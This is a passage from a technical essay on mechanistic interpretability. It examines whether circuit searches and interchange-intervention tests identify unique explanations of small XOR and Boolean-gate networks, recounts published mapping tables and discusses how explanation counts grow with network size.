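Only 5 of the 16 pairs change the formula's output. A neuron with no influence on the output therefore agrees with the formula on the other 11 pairs and has an IIA of 11/16, or about 0.69. The count for P is also 5, so such a neuron has the same IIA there.

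An IIA of 0.69 is therefore not evidence for this formula, even though it looks like a partial success. Méloux and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only an IIA of 1. In a network with four possible inputs, this rule is strict, because one wrong pair is enough to reject a group. Researchers who accept lower values in larger models need to know what a group with no influence would score on their formula and inputs.

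### Searching over groups of neurons

For each formula, the search tries mapping every intermediate variable to different groups of neurons. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each has six hidden neurons, which form 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty groups. A formula with two intermediate variables therefore has 63² = 3,969 possible mappings, or 602 if the two groups may not share a neuron. A mapping is perfect if every intermediate variable has an IIA of 1.

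Many perfect mappings differ only by neurons that have no influence. For example, if h₃ passes the test for Q, then h₃ together with any such neuron also passes. Méloux and colleagues therefore count only minimal mappings. They define a perfect mapping as minimal if there is "no other mapping with larger images", where a variable's image is the group of neurons assigned to it. Taken literally, the printed definition describes a maximal mapping.

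Their results imply the opposite rule. For one XOR network, they list h₁ and h₃, both in the first hidden layer, as two separate locations for OR, with NAND in h₂, the layer's only other neuron. If h₂ passes the test for NAND, the pair {h₁, h₃} must pass for OR. This is because copying the pair from a source into a base gives the same three activations as copying h₂ from the base into the source, which the test of h₂ already covers. The literal rule would keep the pair and discard the single neurons, but the list contains only the single neurons. So a perfect mapping should count as minimal if no other perfect mapping of the same formula has smaller images, meaning groups that lie inside the first mapping's groups.

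In the hand-built network, the search would put Q in {h₃} and P in {h₁, h₂}. This mapping is perfect, and neither h₁ nor h₂ can carry P alone. For instance, with base 00 and source 01, copying only h₁ changes nothing, but the formula requires the output 1.

### One variable at a time

IIA replaces one variable per test. A mapping can be perfect in this sense and still fail when we replace two variables together.

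One example is a network with three hidden neurons, u, v and w. Both u and v compute OR, while w is 1 on 00, 1/2 on 01 and 10, and 0 on 11. The output neuron fires when u + v + 2w − 5/2 is positive.

| Input | u | v | w | Sum | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

If we assign P to u and Q to w, all 16 pairs agree for each variable, so the mapping is perfect. The mapping that assigns P to v is also perfect, by symmetry.

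The mapping fails when we copy both P and Q from the source 00 into the base 01. The formula then has P = 0 and Q = 1, so it gives 0. In the network, u becomes 0 and w becomes 1, but v keeps its value of 1 from the base. The sum is 0 + 1 + 2 − 5/2 = 1/2, so the output is 1. If P and Q can come from different sources, there are 4³ = 64 combinations of a base and two sources, and the mapping fails on 9 of them.

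Assigning P to the pair {u, v} removes all 9 failures, so this mapping passes the joint test. But the search would discard it as non-minimal, because u alone passes the one-variable test. The search would still count the two mappings that fail the joint test.

Joint interventions reveal parts of the computation that the mapping leaves out. When only one variable is replaced, the rest of the network still gets its values from a single base input, so a neuron outside the mapping can supply information that the mapped neurons lack. When both are replaced, the formula's output depends only on the replacement values, so any influence from an unmapped neuron can show up as a wrong output.

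### The mappings in two XOR networks

Méloux and colleagues tested two hand-picked formulas on the XOR network in their main text. One is Bob's, and the other is Alice's OR of "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁". Both have perfect mappings in the network, and together they have 159 minimal perfect mappings. So neither the algorithm nor its location is unique under this test.

At least 87 of the 159 mappings must spread at least one variable over several neurons. With six hidden neurons, there are only 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign a single neuron to each of two variables, even if both may use the same one, so two formulas give at most 72 such mappings.

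All 56 formulas were tested on the XOR network in the appendix, which has the same shape, and only 4 have perfect mappings. In the table, h₁ to h₃ are the neurons of the first hidden layer, and g₁ and g₂ are two of the three neurons in the second. Every first-level gate in the formulas takes x₁ and x₂ as inputs.

| Number | Formula | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Minimal mappings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
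| 1 | AND(NAND, OR) | NAND in h₂, OR in h₁ or h₃ | – | 2 |
| 2 | NOR(AND, NOR) | AND in h₂, NOR in h₁ or h₃ | – | 2 |
| 39 | AND(NOR(AND, NOR), OR) | AND in h₂, NOR and OR in h₁ and h₃ in either order | NOR(AND, NOR) in g₁ or g₂ | 4 |
| 40 | NOR(OR(AND, NOR), NOR) | AND in h₂, the two NORs in h₁ and h₃ in either order | OR(AND, NOR) in g₁ or g₂ | 4 |

That makes 12 mappings, all built from single neurons. The main-text network has more than ten times as many from just two formulas, so two networks of the same shape, trained on the same gate, can have very different numbers of mappings.

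The table does not fit the printed definition of IIA. When h₁ is copied from the source 01 into the base 00, two of the mappings require different outputs, but the network can give only one. One mapping of formula 1 puts OR in h₁, so the copy sets OR to 1. NAND is also 1 on the base, so the output must be 1. One mapping of formula 39 puts NOR in h₁, so the copy sets NOR to 0. The OR that feeds the last gate keeps its base value of 0, so the output must be 0. Either the program tests mappings by a somewhat different rule from the printed one, or some of the entries are wrong.

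Formulas 1 and 2 make the same predictions, and so do 39 and 40, so the conflict is only between the two pairs. Dropping either pair leaves the location ambiguous, because each remaining formula has at least two locations. But it weakens the evidence for several algorithms, because the formulas within each pair differ only in where the negations are. The main-text network is a better example of several algorithms, since Alice's and Bob's formulas differ in more than negation.

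The mappings of formula 1 have the same weakness as those in the u, v, w network. If both are perfect, copying h₃ from 01 into the base 00 must give the output 1. Copying h₁ and h₂ from 00 into the base 01 produces the same three activations, so the output is again 1. But if h₁ carries OR and h₂ carries NAND, then OR = 0 and the formula's output should be 0. The mapping with OR in h₁ therefore fails this joint test, and the one with OR in h₃ fails by the same argument. The pair {h₁, h₃} would pass every joint test, as {u, v} does.

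### Variables that are not groups of neurons

Alice's formula has perfect mappings in the trained main-text network but none in the hand-built network that *Paper Spotlight* uses to introduce her. The hand-built network has three hidden neurons and so seven groups, none of which passes the test for "x₁ but not x₂". The group {h₁, h₃} comes closest to Alice's reading, since her signal is h₁ − h₃, but it fails with the base 01 and the source 11. Copying the group's values from the source makes all three neurons 1, and the network outputs 0. Her formula requires 1, because "x₂ but not x₁" is still true on the base.

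We can find her signal with a different type of intervention. We treat the three activations as a point in space and replace only its component along the direction (1, 0, −1). This moves h₁ and h₃ by equal and opposite amounts until h₁ − h₃ has its value from the source. With the base 00 and the source 10, h₁ goes from 0 to 1/2 and h₃ from 0 to −1/2. The output neuron's sum is then 1/2 + 0 + 1 − 1/2 = 1, so the output is 1, as Alice's formula requires. The other 15 pairs also match her formula, and the same method works for her second signal. Whether Alice's explanation passes in this network therefore depends on whether we allow a mapping to use directions like this one.

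One drawback of this intervention is that it puts the network in a state that no input produces, because a sigmoid neuron can't have an activation of −1/2. Copying whole neurons can also create combinations of activations that never occur, but each neuron still has a value that it takes on some input.

There are infinitely many directions, so we cannot list them all. The number of groups of neurons is finite, but it doubles with every added neuron, and a layer of 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ groups. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), another method by Geiger and colleagues, replaces enumeration with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. It rotates the axes of a layer's activation space, assigns each variable to some of the rotated axes, and adjusts the rotation so that interchange interventions along those axes agree with the formula as often as possible.

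DAS can run on language models, but each run returns only one rotation. If the score is low, the variable may be absent or the optimisation may have got stuck. A high score doesn't show how many other rotations would score equally well. In a tiny network, enumerating groups of neurons can show whether any group matches the variable and how many match it equally well.

### Comparing the two searches

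The two searches use different tests and also count different things.

| | Circuit-first | Algorithm-first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What runs during the test | only the circuit | the whole network |
| What has to agree | the outputs, and each neuron's bits with its gate | the outputs after interchange interventions |
| Where a gate can be | in one neuron | in a group of neurons |
| Gates allowed | many two-input gates, including implication, and copies | AND, OR and their negations |
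| What counts separately | every consistent choice of gates and thresholds | minimal mappings only |

A perfect circuit shows that the parts we keep are enough to reproduce the output. The interpretation step doesn't test whether a neuron's label matches its effect on later neurons for activations other than those that occur on the four inputs. A perfect mapping gives some evidence about effects, because the output must respond correctly when we change a variable. But it doesn't show that the mapped neurons are enough by themselves, since the rest of the network keeps running. In the u, v, w network, for example, one mapping leaves out v even though v helps compute the output.

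Circuit-first search needs no list of formulas, so it can find an algorithm that nobody thought of, provided that each gate fits in one neuron. Algorithm-first search allows gates to be spread across neurons but can only confirm formulas on its list. Neither search can represent the three-level circuit that counts the ones in its input, because the count has three values and both searches work with bits. An interchange intervention could still test the count if somebody added it as a three-valued variable.

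The appendix network went through both searches, so we can compare their results directly. Half of circuit 8's 24 interpretations assign NAND to h₁ and NOR to h₂, and one of these is Bob's formula. The algorithm-first search also finds Bob's formula, but with the roles of h₁ and h₂ exchanged. It places NAND in h₂ and OR in h₁ or h₃. The other 12 interpretations of circuit 8 assign NAND to h₂ and NOR to h₁, which matches the algorithm-first mappings up to a negation.

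The mismatch suggests that a label can fit a neuron's activations without fitting the neuron's role in the full computation. The first 12 interpretations could still be correct, because they describe a circuit running alone, while the mappings describe the intact network.

In the appendix network, circuit-first search found 114,230 interpretations and algorithm-first search found 12 mappings. In the main-text network, the counts were 45,543 and 159. The two searches count different things, so these ratios don't show that one test is thousands of times stricter than the other. The interpretations come from every perfect circuit, and two of them may differ only in how a gate treats bits that never occur. The mappings come from a limited list of formulas, two for the main-text network and 56 for the appendix one, and the minimality rule discards all larger groups. The gap would shrink if circuit-first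 search kept only the smallest circuits and algorithm-first search counted every group that passes.

Méloux and colleagues add the two figures for the main-text network. The sum mixes two units and could include the same explanation twice, once as an interpretation of a circuit and once as a mapping.

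## When two explanations count as different

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a method but give different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network. The condition on goal and method excludes harmless differences. For example, a list of weights and a Boolean formula can both describe a network correctly because they serve different purposes. Two different formulas from the same search are incompatible under this definition.

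Two explanations count as different under the definition if they differ at all in algorithm or location. The tables for the XOR network in the paper's appendix are detailed enough to show how much the explanations differ. The recounts below are not in the paper, but readers can check them against those tables.

### Gates that differ only on cases that never occur

Circuit 8 of the appendix network has two neurons in the first hidden layer, h₁ and h₂, and two in the second, g₁ and g₂. Its 24 interpretations use six sets of thresholds, with four interpretations for each set. For each set, the table below shows which function of x₁ and x₂ each neuron's bit computes.

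| Interpretations | h₁ | h₂ | g₁ | g₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | NAND | NOR | XNOR | NAND |
| 5–8 | NAND | NOR | XNOR | XOR |
| 9–12 | NAND | NOR | AND | XOR |
| 13–16 | NOR | NAND | XNOR | NAND |
| 17–20 | NOR | NAND | XNOR | XOR |
| 21–24 | NOR | NAND | AND | XOR |

For any input, the four interpretations in each row all assign a given neuron the same bit. They differ only in the gates that are supposed to compute each layer's bits from the previous layer's.

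Interpretations 1 and 2, for example, differ only at the output neuron, which is NOT g₁ in interpretation 1 and g₂ AND NOT g₁ in interpretation 2.

| Input | g₁ | g₂ | NOT g₁ | g₂ AND NOT g₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two gates disagree only when g₁ and g₂ are both 0, and no input produces that combination. Méloux and colleagues use this pair to illustrate that different interpretations lead to different explanations. The first formula ignores g₂ and the second needs it, but the four inputs don't favor either. An experimenter could decide between them by forcing both neurons to 0. The circuit-first search makes no such intervention, so it keeps both explanations.

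The number 24 also depends on the list of gates. The search evidently leaves out XOR and XNOR, because interpretations using them would also fit and would have been counted. For instance, g₁ in interpretations 1 to 4 could be the XNOR of h₁ and h₂ instead of an implication. Adding these two gates raises the count for the same six sets of thresholds from 24 to 64.

The six sets assign different bits to the neurons on real inputs, but they conflict less than they seem to. The activation of h₁ is above −0.003 unless both inputs are 1, and above 0.321 only if both inputs are 0. It therefore has at least three levels and rises with the number of zeros in the input. "h₁ is NAND" and "h₁ is NOR" each describe part of this pattern, and they exclude each other only because the search allows one threshold per neuron.

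### The same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped

In the appendix network, formula 1, which is Bob's AND(NAND, OR), and formula 2, NOR(AND, NOR), use the same neurons in the same roles. They differ only in the names of the two values, so h₂ carries NAND in formula 1 and AND in formula 2. Méloux and colleagues say they exclude trivial negations, but they did not exclude this pair.

Interchange interventions can't distinguish the two formulas in any network, because we can copy an activation without deciding whether a high value means 0 or 1. If we copy h₂ from the source 01 into the base 11, then in formula 1, NAND becomes 1 and OR stays 1, so the output should be 1. In formula 2, AND becomes 0 and NOR stays 0, so the output should also be 1. The predictions match for the other pairs of inputs too. Every network with a perfect mapping for one formula therefore has a perfect mapping for the other,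 and counting both automatically doubles the total.

Formulas 39 and 40 form a similar pair. If we merge both pairs, the four algorithms become two and the 12 mappings become six. If we also drop the second pair because of its redundant last gate, the appendix network has one algorithm, in two locations.

### One algorithm in two places

The two locations of Bob's formula differ only in whether h₁ or h₃ carries OR. They count as incompatible under the 2025 definition, but h₁ and h₃ can both carry OR, so the mappings contradict each other only if each is read as saying that no other neuron carries it. If both mappings are perfect, that reading is false for both, because copying either neuron by itself can change the output.

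If the published mappings are right, copying either h₁ or h₃ from 00 into the base 01 changes the output from 1 to 0. This means h₃ is not a spare copy of h₁, because with a spare, switching one neuron off would leave the output unchanged. The two neurons are therefore not a case of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, calls "overdetermination", in which several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour independently.

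We can work out more by comparing two interventions:

- Copy h₁ from the source 01 into the base 00. The mapping with OR in h₁ requires the output 1.
- Copy h₃ from the source 00 into the base 01. The mapping with OR in h₃ requires the output 0.

In both runs, h₁ has its activation from input 01 and h₃ has its activation from input 00. Only h₂ differs between the runs, so its activations on 00 and 01 must differ enough to change the output. NAND is 1 on both inputs, so h₂ carries information that NAND leaves out. This is consistent with the thresholds for circuit 8, where h₂ is above 0.693 on 00 and below it on 01. Both mappings therefore describe h₂ incompletely, and the apparent choice between two locations for OR depends on the missing information.

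### Circuits inside circuits

Two perfect circuits also count as different if one contains the other. Both can be enough to reproduce the network's outputs, and they conflict only if we also claim that everything outside a circuit is irrelevant to the full network.

Counting nested circuits separately can quickly inflate the total. If we can add seven connections to a perfect circuit in any combination without changing its output, that one circuit yields 2⁷ = 128 perfect circuits, more than the 85 in the main-text network. A large total could therefore reflect many ways of computing XOR or one way with some idle connections. The number of subset-minimal circuits would be more informative, since none of them contains another. Nesting doesn't account for every perfect XOR circuit, however, since the 2026 LessWrong series also found some that were not nested.

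### A general test of equivalence

Sun and Toneva propose a rule that covers such cases. They call a circuit an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation describes the circuit faithfully through a permitted mapping. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, which means that each can explain every circuit the other can.

Their formal version allows for small differences. It starts from a distance d between two circuits, based on their activations on the task's inputs. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of implementations of two interpretations, the distance between the interpretations is

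d_H(S₁, S₂) = max( sup_{F in S₁} d(F, S₂), sup_{G in S₂} d(G, S₁) )

Here d(F, S₂) is the greatest lower bound of the distances from F to the members of S₂. The formula, known as the Hausdorff distance, measures how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from every implementation of the other. Two interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if this distance is less than ε.

Two explanations can both be true of the same network. If the sets of networks they describe share at least one member, that network has both explanations, which is the failure of identifiability that Méloux and colleagues found. If the sets are identical, every network with one explanation also has the other, so counting the two explanations separately is double counting.

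We can apply the exact version of the rule to the four cases:

| Pair | 2025 definition | Rule of Sun and Toneva |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretations 1 and 2 of circuit 8 | different algorithms | not equivalent if the mapping must also hold when g₁ and g₂ are both 0 |
| Formulas 1 and 2 | different algorithms | equivalent if a mapping may read either a high or a low activation as 1 |
| OR in h₁ and OR in h₃ | different locations | one interpretation with two mappings |
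| A circuit and a larger one containing it | different locations | two circuits that may implement the same interpretation |

Alice's and Bob's formulas count as different as long as variables correspond to groups of whole neurons, because the hand-built network in *Paper Spotlight* then implements only Bob's. If we also allow mappings that use directions in activation space, that network no longer distinguishes them.

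Whether two explanations count as different therefore depends on which mappings we permit. Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and we permit only one mapping, the interpretation has exactly one implementation. If the interpretation has no internal steps and we permit every mapping, every circuit with the right outputs implements it. A researcher has to choose something between these extremes, and the rule for equivalence doesn't specify what to choose.

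Sun and Toneva also built a practical test that doesn't require knowing either network's interpretation. It makes variants of one network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the variants' activations are closer to the original's than to a second network's. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither should be consistently closer to the variants. A score of 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks, and 0 means the variants are always closer to their own original.

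They tried the test on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish known algorithms in different networks. The test doesn't help choose between Alice's and Bob's explanations of a single network, because it compares networks, not explanations.

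### The argument, premise by premise

The case against unique explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers accept explanations because they pass tests such as circuit error and IIA.
2. Many explanations of the same network pass these tests.
3. The explanations that pass conflict with one another.
4. So the tests do not single out one explanation.

A critic of the first premise can object that the tests in the 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues are weaker than the theory behind them. IIA comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong form of the theory that allows any intervention on the algorithm, including changes to several variables at once. Méloux and colleagues changed one variable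 at a time. The objection is fair for particular mappings, since some pass when variables are changed one at a time but fail when several are changed together. It is weaker against the premise itself, which is about the tests researchers use. Many circuit studies rely mainly on matching outputs, which *how far can observation take us*, another entry in the LessWrong series, calls "observational faithfulness".

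The recounts weaken the second premise, because many of the explanations are variants of each other. But the conclusion requires only two different explanations, so replacing "many" with "several" in the premise does not affect it. The main-text network has perfect mappings for both Alice's and Bob's formulas, which are not relabellings of each other. Alice's variable "x₁ but not x₂" is 1 on a single input, while each of Bob's variables is 1 on three.

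The third premise is the most vulnerable. Several of the supposed conflicts aren't real, and a defender of uniqueness can combine the remaining explanations into one. If both h₁ and h₃ carry OR, the single correct explanation is that both do. This works well for locations but is harder to apply to Alice's and Bob's formulas, because each is meant to be a complete account of how the output arises. A network might run both computations in parallel, but the formulas passing separate tests doesn't establish that it does. The combined account would be a new explanation that needs its own test.

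We can often tell whether two explanations conflict by comparing their predictions. Formulas 1 and 2 make the same prediction for every intervention, so they don't conflict. Interpretations 1 and 2 of circuit 8 make different predictions when g₁ and g₂ are both 0, so at most one can be right about that case. By this standard, the third premise holds for some pairs but not others.

Pragmatists can accept all three premises and ask why the conclusion matters. In their view, an explanation is a tool for predicting and controlling a system, and two tools can work equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends this view and makes it more precise. A researcher should specify which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. If we only ask about the output on the four Boolean inputs, either interpretation of circuit 8 will do. If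 we also ask what happens when g₁ and g₂ are both 0, one of them will give the wrong answer.

The same paper still treats identifiability as a serious problem, because explanations that fit equally well on the tested cases can diverge on new ones. This also matters to a pragmatist who wants to control a network, since control usually means putting the network into states the tests may not have covered. A pragmatist can therefore do without a unique explanation only for questions the tests already answer.

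*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* draws too strong a conclusion when it infers from the existence of several circuits that the source of a network's behaviour is non-identifiable. The premises support only the claim that the tests used don't identify the source. Other tests might identify it, just as forcing two neurons to 0 would distinguish two readings of circuit 8.

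### Explanations of random networks

Méloux and colleagues also searched networks with random, untrained weights that happened to compute a gate, and found several explanations for them. This supports the second premise and shows that a network can have several explanations without being trained. It doesn't show that the explanations are false. A random network that outputs XOR on all four inputs does compute XOR, so it must have some mechanism that an explanation could describe correctly.

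Sutter and colleagues obtained a more troubling result with networks that could not do the task. They varied the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm, using three kinds:

- The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so that each variable corresponds to a group of neurons.
- A linear map rotates or reflects the activation space first.
- A non-linear map passes the activations through another, reversible neural network.

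They proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions: the number of possible inputs is at most countably infinite, every layer keeps the inputs distinct, every layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Because no layer loses information about the input, a complex enough map can compute any of the algorithm's variables from the activations. Because every output is reachable from every layer, the map can also assign activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires.

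The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments also tested untrained networks. On the indirect object identification task, randomly initialised language models reached an IIA of 100 percent with non-linear maps, for an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order in which the two names appear. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out examples, so the map had not memorised the test cases. A random MLP with hidden layers of 16 neurons had an IIA of over 80 percent for an algorithm that compares two pairs of vectors. However, an algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

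These results cast more doubt on the first premise's tests than the enumerations do. An algorithm for identifying indirect objects passes even on a network that can't identify them, so the tests accept a false explanation. Alice's and Bob's explanations could at least be true. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and they find no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

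Méloux and colleagues found several mappings in tiny networks even though they assigned variables to groups of whole neurons, which corresponds to the identity map, the most restrictive of the three. Banning non-linear maps would therefore not make explanations unique.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper, recommends comparing each finding with what the same method finds in a randomised network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reserves the term "dead salmon" for explanations of systems known to contain no relevant mechanism. This includes the language models that can't do the task, but not the random networks that happen to compute a gate.

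Comparing a trained network with a random one works well for the language models. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer non-linear map had a nearly perfect IIA both before and after training, so its score isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. For a tiny XOR network, the comparison doesn't help us decide between Alice's formula and Bob's. A random network that also computes XOR may have several valid explanations of its own, and finding them isn't evidence against either formula in the trained network.

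## How the number of explanations changes with size, task and training

The two XOR networks in the 2025 paper have the same shape but very different numbers of explanations. Two networks are too few to tell which numbers are typical or what causes the difference, so Méloux and colleagues ran both searches on many more networks, each starting from different random weights, and varied the size, the task and the training.

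### The design and its filters

Each network has two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons, and one output for each of its n gates, so its layer sizes are (2, k, k, n). Training stops when the mean squared error between the outputs and the correct bits falls below n × 10⁻³.

A mean squared error below 0.001 is a strict requirement for a single gate. If the four inputs are equally common and free of noise, their squared errors add up to less than 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, so no output misses its target by more than about 0.06. An output above 0.5 counts as 1, so every such network has learned its gate.

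At k = 5 there are too many circuits to test them all. The researchers tested only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, where sparsity is the share of the network's components that a circuit leaves out. If the components are connections, the cutoff has these effects for n = 1:

| k | Connections | Most connections a circuit may keep | Share of subsets the cutoff removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
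| 2 | 10 | 6 | 17% |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 5% |
| 4 | 28 | 19 | 2% |
| 5 | 40 | 27 | 0.8% |

The circuit-first counts are therefore lower bounds, and they may be too low by much more than the last column suggests. Circuits that keep nearly all of the network's neurons and connections are the most likely to reproduce its output, and they also have the most parts to label. The algorithm-first search has no such cutoff.

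The published comparison also leaves out networks in which a search found no valid interpretation or mapping. Dropping these zeros raises the medians, whereas the cutoff lowers them.

At k = 2, XOR networks should have no valid interpretations and so drop out of the median. An XOR circuit needs at least seven of the ten connections to be readable as logic gates with one threshold per neuron. Its sparsity is then at most 0.3, which fails the cutoff, and counting neurons as components too would lower it further. The three-level circuit has six connections and might pass, but it has no interpretation under the search's rules.

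This is an effect of the cutoff, because *how far can observation take us* reports several perfect circuits in an XOR network with k = 2. If the size experiment mixed XOR with easier gates, the median covers only the easier gates at k = 2 but all the gates at k = 5. The growth in interpretations is therefore less certain than the growth in mappings.

### Larger networks have more explanations

As k increased from 2 to 5, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. Networks with several interpretations would still have several without the cutoff, because testing more circuits can only add interpretations.

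Méloux and colleagues had considered two possible effects of increasing network size. A larger network has more combinations of neurons and connections, so more of them might pass the tests. But it also has more capacity than the task needs, and might use only a small part of it, which would leave fewer valid explanations.

We can compare the growth in explanations with the growth in candidates:

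| | k = 2 | k = 5 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits without loose ends | 99 | 7,339,040,223 | 74 million times |
| Median interpretations | 38 | 910,000 | 24,000 times |
| Pairs of neuron groups | 225 | 1,046,529 | 4,700 times |
| Median minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 | 460 times |

The pairs of neuron groups are the possible mappings for a formula with two intermediate variables, such as Bob's.

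The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, but the number of candidates grew faster, so a smaller share of candidates passed. Interpretations per candidate circuit fell by a factor of about 3,000, and mappings per pair of groups fell by a factor of about 10. The true declines are probably steeper, because larger circuits also allow more combinations of labels, and formulas with more than two variables have far more possible mappings.

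The number of interpretations can rise even if only a small part of the network affects the output. Keeping or dropping a neuron that has no influence on the output doesn't change the circuit error, and if the neuron is kept, the search gives it its own labels. Idle neurons therefore raise the circuit-first count.

Minimal mappings are better evidence on this point, because the minimality rule discards groups padded with idle neurons. The list of formulas doesn't grow with k either, since every network has the same depth. The extra mappings must therefore come from new locations for formulas that already passed in smaller networks, or from formulas on the same list that pass only in larger ones.

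*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the active part of a network directly, by estimating how many neurons in the first hidden layer took part in the computation. Its networks were trained on a different task, adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 31. With the reference learning rule, widening the hidden layer from 32 to 2,048 neurons raised the estimate from 30 to 332 active neurons but lowered their share of the layer from 94 to 16 percent.

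Those networks used more neurons as they got wider, but a larger share of their neurons sat idle. If the Boolean networks do the same, their search space can grow while the share of active neurons shrinks. The experiment used three seeds and did not count explanations, so it supports this account only indirectly.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect more working circuits in larger networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that different sets of connections must often produce nearly the same result. For example, if 20 components each add a number between −1 and 1 to a final score, they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, whose totals all lie in a range no wider than 20. At least two totals must therefore differ by less than 0.00002, which is too little to change the network's decision unless the decision is nearly tied. Each additional component doubles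 the number of subsets but widens the range by at most 1.

This counting argument doesn't guarantee that either subset gives the network's answer, because both totals could be wrong in the same way. The paper's theorem makes the stronger claim that several circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the behaviour to within a small error.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that larger hidden layers significantly increase the number of equivalent circuits, which matches the 2025 result about size. The conference page lists no author names and has only an abstract, without counts or effect sizes, so we can compare the direction of the two results but not the rate of growth.

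Later work cites the 2025 finding in general terms. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the number of valid explanations as growing substantially with model size. The 2025 measurements cover networks with four to ten hidden neurons. The number rises steeply over that range, but we can't extrapolate a growth rate from it to networks with thousands of neurons.

The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares separately trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Larger networks differed less from one another in their behaviour, internal activity and weights. This is compatible with the rise in explanations with network size, because the paper measures differences between networks, while the enumerations count explanations within each network. Two large networks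 could be nearly alike and still have thousands of mappings each.

### Learning several gates at once

Méloux and colleagues also kept k at 3 and trained networks on one to six gates, drawn from AND, OR, XOR, implication and their negations. Each network had two shared inputs and a separate output for each gate. The researchers expected networks that learned more gates to use their neurons more efficiently, with a smaller part of the network serving each gate.

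The number of explanations per gate fell in both searches as the number of gates rose to four. This decline was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the changes beyond four gates were not.

The sparsity cutoff probably doesn't explain why networks with more gates had fewer interpretations. A network with six gates has 6 + 9 + 18 = 33 connections, of which 15 lead only to the five outputs that a circuit for one gate doesn't need. If these 15 count as excluded components, every such circuit has a sparsity of at least 45 percent and passes the cutoff. In a network with one gate, the cutoff removes every circuit with more than 12 connections. The cutoff would therefore favour higher counts for networks with more gates, the opposite of the reported result. If sparsity instead refers only to the part of the network that serves one gate, the cutoff treats all the networks alike.

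The stopping rule also changes with n. If the error is an average over all the outputs, training can stop at an error of 0.006 for a network with six gates, compared with 0.001 for one gate. Every output still rounds to the correct bit, because the squared errors on the 4 × 6 = 24 outputs add up to less than 0.144, and a single wrong output would contribute at least 0.25. So the networks with more gates have learned all their gates, although their activations may be less sharp.

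Sharing hidden neurons may reduce the number of explanations because a neuron that feeds several outputs has to suit all of them, which leaves less freedom in how each gate uses it. However, on their conference poster, Méloux and colleagues list multi-task training among the changes that do not make explanations unique.

### Harder and easier gates

How demanding a task is depends on the type of gates as well as their number. A single neuron can compute AND, OR or implication, but not XOR. Méloux and colleagues compared these four gates in 100 experiments with k = 3 and one gate per network. They plotted the number of explanations for each gate but did not say in the text which gate had the most.

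*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* calls task complexity a strong predictor of non-uniqueness and reports that simpler tasks "collapse networks to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits". This sounds contradictory, because one pathway suggests a unique explanation and redundant circuits suggest many.

An extreme example with AND shows how both can be true. A network with k = 3 can compute AND by feeding both inputs to one neuron in the first hidden layer, which feeds one neuron in the second, which feeds the output. This uses four of the 18 connections. If the other 14 have weights of zero, we can keep or delete each of them without changing the output, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of connections are perfect circuits, all containing the same four working connections.

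A seven-connection XOR circuit leaves only 11 other connections, which can be included or left out in at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. The easier gate can therefore have eight times as many circuits around one pathway, even if it has no more ways of computing its output.

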